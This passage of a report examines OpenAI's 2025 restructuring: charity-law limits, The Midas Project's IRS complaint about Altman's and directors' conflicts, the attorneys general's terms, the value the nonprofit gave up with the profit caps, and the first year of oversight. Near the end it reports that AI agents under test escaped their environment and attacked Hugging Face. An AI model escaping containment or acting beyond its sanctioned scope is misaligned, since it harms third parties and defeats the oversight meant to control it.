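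The law also limits who can gain from a charity. It forbids any inurement, which is when a charity's earnings go to insiders such as its directors and executives. It allows private benefit, an advantage to anyone, including outsiders, only if that benefit is incidental to the charitable work. Neither rule stops a charity from paying its executives reasonably or owning a business. When a charity shares a business with investors, courts look at whether it keeps enough control to make the business serve the charitable purpose. OpenAI's exemption had therefore relied on nonprofit control since 2019. Before any of the appeals, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) reported experts' doubts about whether the arrangement still fit the law.

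The petitioners' main evidence was Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. For its $10 billion, Microsoft reportedly got up to 75% of profits until it recovered the investment, and then 49%, with 2% going to the nonprofit, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion. The split is lopsided, but Microsoft isn't an insider in the usual sense, and investors are entitled to a return they negotiate at arm's length, as OpenAI says Microsoft did.

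OpenAI's lawyers compared the company to Mozilla, whose foundation controls the corporation that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that a charity can run a large business through a subsidiary. The comparison doesn't help much with the harder question of whether outside investors' returns could reduce the charity's own, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary and has no outside investors.

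### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project filed its complaint, a request for the IRS to look into a charity, on 10 July 2025. Anyone can make such a request, and doing so doesn't make the filer a party to any proceeding. *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations* (Singh, 2025) incorrectly called the complaint a suit.

Its main subject was Altman, who ran the for-profit and also sat on the nonprofit's board. The Midas Project argued that this put him on both sides of a negotiation between the two, and that he might receive shares worth billions of dollars. Press reports had mentioned a 7% stake, which Altman denied. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, it would have been worth $21 billion.

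OpenAI replied that Altman had no direct equity. It had said earlier that nobody had decided whether its leaders would get any. These statements answered the charge of inurement through shares at the time, because a possible future grant is not a violation. Even an actual grant could be legal if disinterested directors approved it and the total pay was reasonable. Altman still held no direct equity in April 2026, according to Business Today (2026), and had earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024.

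The reply did not address Altman's outside investments. Altman had stakes in companies that worked with OpenAI, including Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the chipmaker Rain AI. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025) also named the fusion company Helion and the longevity company Retro Bio. An executive with no shares in OpenAI could still profit if OpenAI gave a generous contract to a company he had invested in. This is the most serious of the allegations, but having a conflict of interest isn't illegal. To prove inurement, the IRS would need to identify a specific deal in which OpenAI gave more than it received, and neither Singh nor The Shib Daily reported one from the complaint.

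After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest among directors and officers, including Altman. The board disclosed no details, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained in a letter to Altman, so outsiders had little way to learn what the review found.

The Midas Project also challenged three directors whom OpenAI's lawyers had described to Bonta as independent:

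- Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra AI, which resells OpenAI's models to businesses.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, an OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi leads Global Infrastructure Partners, which operates data centers and would gain from OpenAI's demand for computing.

Some of these conflicts are stronger than others. It's hard to see how a customer such as Quora would gain from uncapped returns for OpenAI's investors. Ogunlesi's interest is more directly related to the restructuring, whose stated aim was to raise money for computing. Public Citizen had already told the attorneys general that Ogunlesi seemed to have joined the nonprofit's board to further a for-profit mission. Filonov, summarizing The OpenAI Files, noted that OpenAI had not announced that any director would recuse themselves from decisions on the restructuring. Directors can do so without an announcement, so some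 may have.

The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI was using charitable grants to subsidize customers of its business, partly through API credits, which are prepaid use of its models. It gave the example of NextGenAI, a $50 million program for universities and hospitals that, according to Singh, required them to use OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that the $50 million included access to its models as well as research grants, and had cited the program as an example of work the recapitalization would help expand.

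Whether this breaks the rules depends on who paid for the credits. If the charity spent its own money on credits from its own subsidiary, it was buying customers for a business that investors partly own. If the for-profit gave the credits away, the charity lost nothing, and the program was ordinary corporate marketing. The second case seems more likely, because the charity reported gross receipts of only $691,271 for 2024 in the tax return it filed as the OpenAI Foundation. But in that case OpenAI shouldn't have counted the program as charity.

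The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of abandoning safeguards it had once promised the IRS, according to The Shib Daily. A charity can rely on its exemption only while the facts stay close to those in its application. OpenAI's 2016 application included a founding certificate that committed it to seek to open source its technology "when applicable". The California petitioners argued that OpenAI broke the law by later dropping this clause. They may have been right that profit was the motive, but "when applicable" gave OpenAI wide discretion, and the petitioners acknowledged concerns about releasing AI openly.

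Johnston told reporters that OpenAI had "actually admitted" to making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors. This overstates what OpenAI said, because it had acknowledged the investors' conditions but argued that it needed their money to pursue its mission.

### What the IRS can do

The IRS can audit a charity and revoke its exemption. It can also tax insiders who take too much from a public charity. The insider owes 25% of the excess, and 200% if they don't pay the excess back, while managers who knowingly approved the deal owe a smaller tax. This tax would fit the allegations about Altman better than revocation, which would punish the charity for what its leaders did. But the IRS can't stop a restructuring, and audits can take years, so the complaint was unlikely to affect a deal that OpenAI hoped to finish by December.

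Federal law also requires the IRS to keep taxpayers' information confidential. The agency may acknowledge a complaint, but it can't tell the person who filed it whether it opened an audit or what it found. The public usually learns the outcome only if the IRS revokes the charity's exemption, or if the charity discloses the result or goes to court.

No result of The Midas Project's complaint is known. OpenAI's nonprofit was still filing as a tax-exempt organization in November 2025, when Altman signed its 2024 return. That rules out a revocation of its tax-exempt status before then, but an audit could have been under way without outsiders knowing.

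Another group of critics, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026), took the same questions back to California in May 2026. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and argued that evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI's leaders judging its structure by their personal gain. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition also wanted an investigation of OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and of OpenAI executives' links to that company. The 2025 allegations about Altman's investments had not included a specific contract of this kind.

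## What the October 2025 recapitalization granted and refused

On 27 October 2025 Bonta's office signed an agreement not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI completed the deal the next day. The deal eliminated the profit caps and reduced the nonprofit's control, though the nonprofit kept much of the control that the December 2024 plan would have taken from it.

### The terms

The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

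The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

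Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. The required proportion will fall if the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants.

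The PBC's directors may weigh profit against the mission on most matters, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The rule also covers decisions by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The SSC can make OpenAI halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The SSC's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but can't be a PBC director.

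Neither attorney general's office published a definition of "safety and security". The Midas Project warned that OpenAI might classify pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business, so that the mission-only rule would apply to very few decisions. The SSC's full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not released.

The attorneys general also gained some oversight. They get regular meetings with members of the nonprofit's board and with senior PBC staff, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to weaken its rights. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced nearly the same conditions as California's.

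### How the critics' demands fared

Four demands appeared both in the August letter's seven questions and among the six safeguards that Hedley and colleagues had listed in April.

| Demand | Source | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes ahead of profit | Both | Partly met: only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit keeps its power over the business | Question | Partly met: it picks directors and can block releases, but no longer manages |
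| Attorneys general can enforce leaders' duty to the mission | Safeguard | Partly met: they can enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and the agreements |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Both | Refused |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Both | Refused |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-minded project close to AGI | Both | Met on paper |
| Majority of the board is independent | Safeguard | Met on paper |
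| OpenAI discloses directors' financial conflicts | Question | No answer |
| OpenAI releases the operating agreement and profit estimates | Question | No answer |

The pledge to assist another project survives because it is part of OpenAI's charter, and the PBC must publish the charter and use its principles. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI didn't put the pledge in the PBC's certificate, so Not For Private Gain concluded that the pledge doesn't legally bind the company.

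The independence requirement is also weaker than it looks, because the PBC's board decides which of its members are independent. OpenAI counts Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent, the three directors The Midas Project had challenged in its tax complaint. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* added Altman, an employee, to those three and found that four of the PBC's eight directors plausibly weren't independent, which would leave the board without an independent majority.

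The critics got nothing on AGI beyond the general safety powers. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to stop at AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market. The rights now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that leaving AGI to the nonprofit would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

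### What the nonprofit gave up

The Midas Project objected most strongly to the end of the profit caps. In a statement quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, it argued that the caps had already entitled the nonprofit to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows", and that the nonprofit was surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars by accepting a 26% stake. The Midas Project said the Foundation might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", while OpenAI had described it as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever.

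"Already entitled" overstates the case. The nonprofit had a right to whatever was left after investors reached their caps, and in 2025 nothing was left, since OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. The nonprofit gave up a claim to money it would have received only if OpenAI became very successful.

A simplified example shows how much that claim might have been worth. If the caps limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion (an invented figure), the nonprofit would have received everything the company paid out beyond that amount. Under the new deal, it would receive 26% of the total payout instead. This example ignores the warrant, any later dilution and the small capped stake the nonprofit also held.

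| Company's total payout | Nonprofit's money under the caps | Nonprofit's money with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the company paid out about $1.35 trillion. Compared with the caps, the shares give the nonprofit $130 billion more if the company pays out $0.5 trillion and $6.4 trillion less if it pays out $10 trillion. If those were the only two possible payouts, the caps would be worth more on average as long as the larger one had more than about a 2% chance.

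The real caps may have totaled much less than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz cited the finance columnist Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion. He thought it was too low, and it didn't include money raised since. With Levine's figure, the break-even point drops to about $370 billion, less than the $500 billion at which investors already valued OpenAI.

The warrant would return some of the loss, but probably not most of it. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. In the example, the nonprofit is $2.7 trillion worse off than under the caps when the company pays out $5 trillion.

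OpenAI's best reply is that a charity may do more good with a secure stake now than with a remote claim on future profits. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the profit caps, the nonprofit might have received nothing for a decade or more, and money for AI safety is presumably more useful before AGI than after it.

One of Mowshowitz's readers made a different argument, that OpenAI would have been worth far less without the restructuring because normal investors would have stayed away. This is a fair criticism of the example, which assumes the company earns the same amount either way. Suppose the restructured company has a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion, and otherwise pays out $0.5 trillion. The nonprofit would still do better with the caps unless keeping them cut that chance to about 4% or less, which is possible. But Mowshowitz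 pointed out that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps for existing ones, and OpenAI's argument about raising money doesn't explain why it lifted those caps too.

The Foundation has made little use of having the money early. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, when it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a percent of that stake.

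Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal on the public's behalf, and Bonta's agreement depended on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Tyler Whitmer, the *Not For Private Gain* organizer, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global problems, that these reviews made an embarrassingly small warrant unlikely. He still doubted that the warrant came close to replacing the caps, and said outsiders couldn't tell without the details.

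### Who moved the outcome

Most of The Midas Project's work came too late to affect OpenAI's largest concession, which was dropping its plan to end nonprofit control on 5 May 2025. The group released The OpenAI Files in June, filed its tax complaint in July and published the open letter with its allies in August, so these could have influenced only the terms that OpenAI and the two offices settled afterwards.

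The attorneys general credited their own offices. Jennings's office attributed the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and dated the start of its review to 9 October 2024, months before the coalition letters. Bonta cited a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI described nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with both offices. Altman had also mentioned civic leaders in May, but OpenAI left them out of its October account. None of these parties is neutral, because elected officials want credit for concessions and a company would rather be seen cooperating with regulators than giving in to activists.

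Whitmer gave the advocates a larger role, saying in the 80,000 Hours interview that public pressure had put "wind at their back" when the attorneys general took on "a really well-heeled opponent". Whitmer helped organize that pressure, so this account isn't neutral either, but one of the terms supports it. In May, *Not For Private Gain* had asked OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate, and in October OpenAI did so for safety and security matters. The attorneys general's lawyers could have thought of this themselves, but The Midas Project can't point to as close a match between its own work and the terms.

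The Midas Project's best claim to have influenced the agreements concerns conflicts of interest. Whitmer praised The OpenAI Files for documenting them, and the agreements require conflict-of-interest policies, committees of independent directors and yearly training for anyone who sits on both boards. But OpenAI kept all three directors the group had criticized and still called them independent. The tax complaint had no visible effect on the terms.

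The size of the stake may also have changed during these months. Press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation. By 11 September, Taylor (2025) was promising more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the percentage also rose, and nobody has publicly explained why.

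Other pressures were unrelated to the campaign. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment. Their concern about those deaths may explain their emphasis on safety better than anything the critics published that summer. OpenAI also had leverage. According to Obsolete, its executives had reportedly discussed leaving California, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that the company wouldn't threaten to leave if sued. Bonta's statement listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California as one of the concessions.

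### The first year under the agreements

Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, responded to the deal by promising to keep fighting it. The lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. In November 2026, the Foundation and the PBC were still operating under the October 2025 structure.

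The trial also produced the best public evidence about the SSC. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter reported no pushback from the company. This is encouraging, since critics had worried that part-time directors would never hold up a valuable product. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and some of the delays may predate the agreements.

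Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and PBC boards, was asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The attorneys general, however, had approved the deal on the understanding that the nonprofit would oversee safety too.

That oversight faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required".

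The SSC's best-known power was little use here because the harm happened before OpenAI released anything. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

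Bonta's office opened its own investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued both the Foundation and the PBC, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state is suing under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so Bonta could probably have brought this case without the restructuring agreements.

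That September, Not For Private Gain also checked 20 commitments in the agreements. It marked five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, mostly because no public information suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the PBC's support for the nonprofit and the independence of the board. The remaining four were unclear, partly met or not yet due. The reviewers were lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on many points.

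One commitment not yet due was to appoint a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met it on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. Whitmer had wondered in 2025 whether the seat would go to a real safety expert or a "shill", and Christiano is clearly an expert. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that the appointment met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, because the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

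The other was the PBC's first annual public report on its progress toward the mission, due around the end of October 2026. There was no sign of it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had used its powers, and whether the nonprofit would keep control after a sale of shares to the public.
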